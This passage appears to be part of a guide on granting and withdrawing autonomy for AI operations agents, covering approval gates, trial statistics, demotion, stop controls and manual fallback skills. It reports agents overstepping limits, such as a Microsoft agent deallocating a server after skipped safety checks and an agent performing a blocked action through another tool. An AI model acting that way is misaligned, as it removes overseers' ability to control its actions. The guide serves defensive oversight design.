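| A suspected intrusion | Read-only, except for agreed containment steps | An apparent fault may be a deliberate defence |
| Failed monitoring | Read-only | Nobody can check the diagnosis or the result |
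| Restarting one of several servers | Bounded autonomy | The harm is small and brief |
| Adding capacity within a budget | Bounded autonomy | The budget caps the cost, and the change is easy to reverse |

Some of these rows need exceptions. A full disk can stop an application, and deleting temporary files may be the quickest fix. A team can let the agent empty one named folder and deny it every other deletion. An identity change can also be urgent, such as when a key has leaked. Cancelling that key is safer than granting new rights, although it may stop a program that still uses it.

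For a shared network, both L and D are large because an outage there stops many applications at once. It may therefore be better for an engineer to approve an agent's repair than to write the command from scratch. A dry run would help the approver by predicting the action's effect and blast radius before anything changes. Google requires any system that its agents use to offer one.

Agents did much worse on unfamiliar faults in *SREGym*. A team shouldn't rely on its agent to notice that a fault is unfamiliar, but it can list the faults the agent may repair and treat everything else as new. AI Operator, for example, hands an incident to an engineer when it can't find the cause or the case falls outside its limits. It passes on its whole investigation so the engineer doesn't have to start again.

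An accident at Microsoft shows why the table includes failed monitoring. An agent had to complete five safety checks before deallocating a virtual server (shutting it down and releasing its hardware). The logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled a similar case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. It had permission to deallocate the server, so only a rule that blocks the action when a check is missing would have stopped it.

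Restarting a server and adding capacity, the two actions suitable for bounded autonomy, still need several limits. A restart is harmless while other servers carry the load, but restarting the last healthy server causes an outage. Adding servers can overload a system they share. If each server opens 50 connections to a database that accepts 1,000, the twenty-first will fail to connect or displace another server's connections, even if the budget covers fifty servers. The limits should therefore cover the number of servers as well as the cost.

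A policy gate can enforce these decisions in a fixed order. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests blocking prohibited actions first, then allowing listed low-risk ones, and sending everything else to a person. The gate blocks safe actions if the categories are too broad, and the team has to spend much of its time maintaining them if they are too narrow.

### When waiting is dangerous

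Suppose an intruder's program is copying shoppers' records at 1,000 a minute. If an agent waits ten minutes for approval to isolate the server, the intruder gets another 10,000 records. If the alarm is false, isolating the server for ten minutes might cost the shop $5,000 in sales. The agent should probably act without waiting for approval.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warns that attackers can use AI to move rapidly from an initial break-in to data theft. It recommends automated responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible", which means people still make the decision, but before the attack. It also advises boards to accept brief interruptions to internet-facing services more often.

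The agency also co-wrote the guidance that recommends that a person approve traffic leaving a network. The two recommendations are compatible because isolating a server closes a connection, while restoring a route opens one. A shop could let its agent close connections without asking but require a person to reopen them. An attacker who knows about this rule could still trigger false alarms to make the agent shut down the shop, so the shop should limit how many servers the agent can isolate in an hour and page an engineer each time it isolates one.

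Review can also cost more than it saves when outages are expensive. If downtime costs $5,000 a minute, a ten-minute review costs about $50,000, which is more than the $10,000 it saves in the first example. That is a reason to let the agent try a restart without review, since a restart can hardly make things worse if the service is already down. The agent should still need approval to delete anything, because a deletion could turn a temporary outage into a permanent loss.

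### How many clean actions are enough?

As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Run modes* advises customers to start in Review mode and watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks. They can then switch to Autonomous mode for the kinds of incident where they consistently approve its proposals. Microsoft still recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts.

Between March and June, Microsoft changed the default for incident response plans from Review to Autonomous. The agent-wide setting, which used to cap every plan, now applies only to plans without a mode of their own. A customer who wants a trial period should therefore select Review for each plan.

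The number of actions matters more than the number of weeks. If the agent's true rate of harmful actions were 1%, the chance of seeing 300 clean independent actions in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

That is just under 5%, so 300 clean actions rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. For more than about 30 actions, dividing three by the number of clean actions gives roughly the same limit:

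| Independent clean actions, with no failures | Harmful rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 600 | 0.5% |

An agent that proposes two route repairs a week will propose only eight in a four-week trial. Even if none of the eight is harmful, that result is consistent with almost one in three of the agent's proposals being harmful over the long run.

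The number of clean actions needed depends on the possible loss. In the first $2 million example, approval costs more than it saves once p falls below about 0.5%. Showing that p is that low takes about 600 clean actions, or almost six years at two a week. For an action that can lose only $5,000, ten might be enough, because even if 26% of actions were harmful, the average loss would be $1,300 per action, less than the cost of a review.

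In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) propose that the number of clean approvals an agent needs to earn autonomy should depend on how much risk the company says it will accept. They calculate that a flat rule of ten requires only a third to a fifteenth of the evidence that such a policy needs. They admit that the agent gate their company sells still uses ten by default. But the gate never lets an agent earn autonomy for 13 of its 33 kinds of action, however clean the agent's record.

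### Why a clean record can mislead

The calculation assumes that the actions are independent. If one faulty program causes 300 restarts in a night, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 300. A team should count separate incidents that cover different times of day, traffic levels and causes.

It also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. Approvals alone are a weak test of an agent. Suppose 3 of 300 proposals were harmful and the reviewer caught each with a probability of 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The chance that the reviewer approved all three is

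0.864³ ≈ 64%.

The record would then show 300 approvals in a row, unless someone traced later damage back to the agent. To separate the agent's reliability from the reviewer's, a team should check the results some days afterwards and count any harmful proposal the reviewer refused as an agent error, even though it did no damage.

Switching to a new model weakens the evidence because the old model took the 300 actions. The new model may be better on average but still make a mistake that the old one never made. Changing a tool has a similar effect. Mehta reports that a tool server could expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved it, and that the protocol had no way to detect this. A team can pin the model and tool versions it uses and replay past incidents before each update, but it should still require approval for each of the agent's actions for a while afterwards.

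Google tests its agents every night on recent real incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and a program checks whether the proposed repair exactly matches the correct one, including the software version. This produces evidence much faster than waiting for failures, and a bad update should show up within a day. The correct answers come partly from on-call engineers, who accept, change or reject repairs suggested by the system. If they accept bad repairs out of habit, the tests will reward the agent for repeating them. Google says an agent's success must be statistically significant before it gets more autonomy, but gives no threshold.

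An agent shouldn't gain autonomy automatically, even if it has a good record. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a person approve and document every increase. The document should list the kind of action, the model and tool versions, and the number of incidents the decision was based on, so that the team can tell when the evidence no longer applies.

### Taking autonomy away

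Demotion can be automatic, because an unnecessary demotion only adds a few approvals. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend protocols that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. Google does this for single requests. When an agent asks to act alone, Actus, the system that carries out the agent's changes, sends the request to an engineer if it finds a raised risk score or something unusual in the live system.

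A single harmful action is usually reason enough to demote the agent for that kind of action, because it reveals a way of failing that nobody had allowed for and that may recur under the same conditions. This is true even though the statistics may not change much. One failure in 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate only from 1% to about 1.6%. The team should find the cause before it starts a new count. The team doesn't have to demote the agent for unrelated actions, unless the cause affects those too, as a faulty memory or an overly broad credential might.

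### Stopping an agent midway

In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the DevOps engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make a mistake worse by taking further actions based on its first wrong decision. Someone therefore has to be able to interrupt it. Google gives its engineers a "Red Button" that can pause every action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 rights everywhere.

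Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause harm. Suppose an agent has moved traffic away from four old servers but has not yet started their replacements. If an engineer revokes its credentials then, the remaining servers may be overloaded, and the agent can no longer move the traffic back. Each step in an agent's plan should therefore leave the system working, and there should be a record of what the agent has done and how to undo it. The engineer can then choose whether to pause the agent, reverse its changes or take over the task.

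*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving reviewers the authority to approve and reverse an agent's actions, withdraw its access to tools and stop it. The stop control has to be outside the agent's reach and cover every route it has to the cloud. Mehta describes an action that Microsoft had blocked in one tool but the agent could still perform through another. The control should also not depend on the systems the agent repairs, because an outage in those systems may disable it too.

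A stop button is useful only if someone has time to press it. An engineer could have stopped Atlassian's script in time to save most of the sites it deleted over 23 minutes, but could not have saved the database that PocketOS lost in nine seconds. Only limits on permissions and delays on deletion can realistically protect against actions that fast.

### Keeping people able to take over

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that trying to preserve manual repair skills artificially is "counterproductive", because manual work can't keep pace with the growth in systems and code. They want engineers to design limits, curate test data and govern agents instead. This makes sense for routine work, but AI Operator still passes the incidents it can't handle to engineers. As Bainbridge argued, engineers will have had less practice for these hard cases. AWS's engineers faced one in the DynamoDB outage,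 when they had to take over from automation that could not repair its own fault.

A company needs to preserve only the manual skills it would use if the agent failed or an attacker took control of it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends practising recovery from backups and testing whether staff can quickly block network traffic and reset every password. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that planted failures can both test reviewers and help maintain their skills.

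The online shop could run an exercise in a copy of its live network, with a route missing and no access to the agent. An engineer would have to find the fault, check why the route was missing, restore it and confirm that customers could pay. The shop could also leave some real daytime repairs to engineers, when a slower recovery costs less. If an engineer can't complete the exercise without the agent, the shop should not count on that engineer to take over at 02:00.
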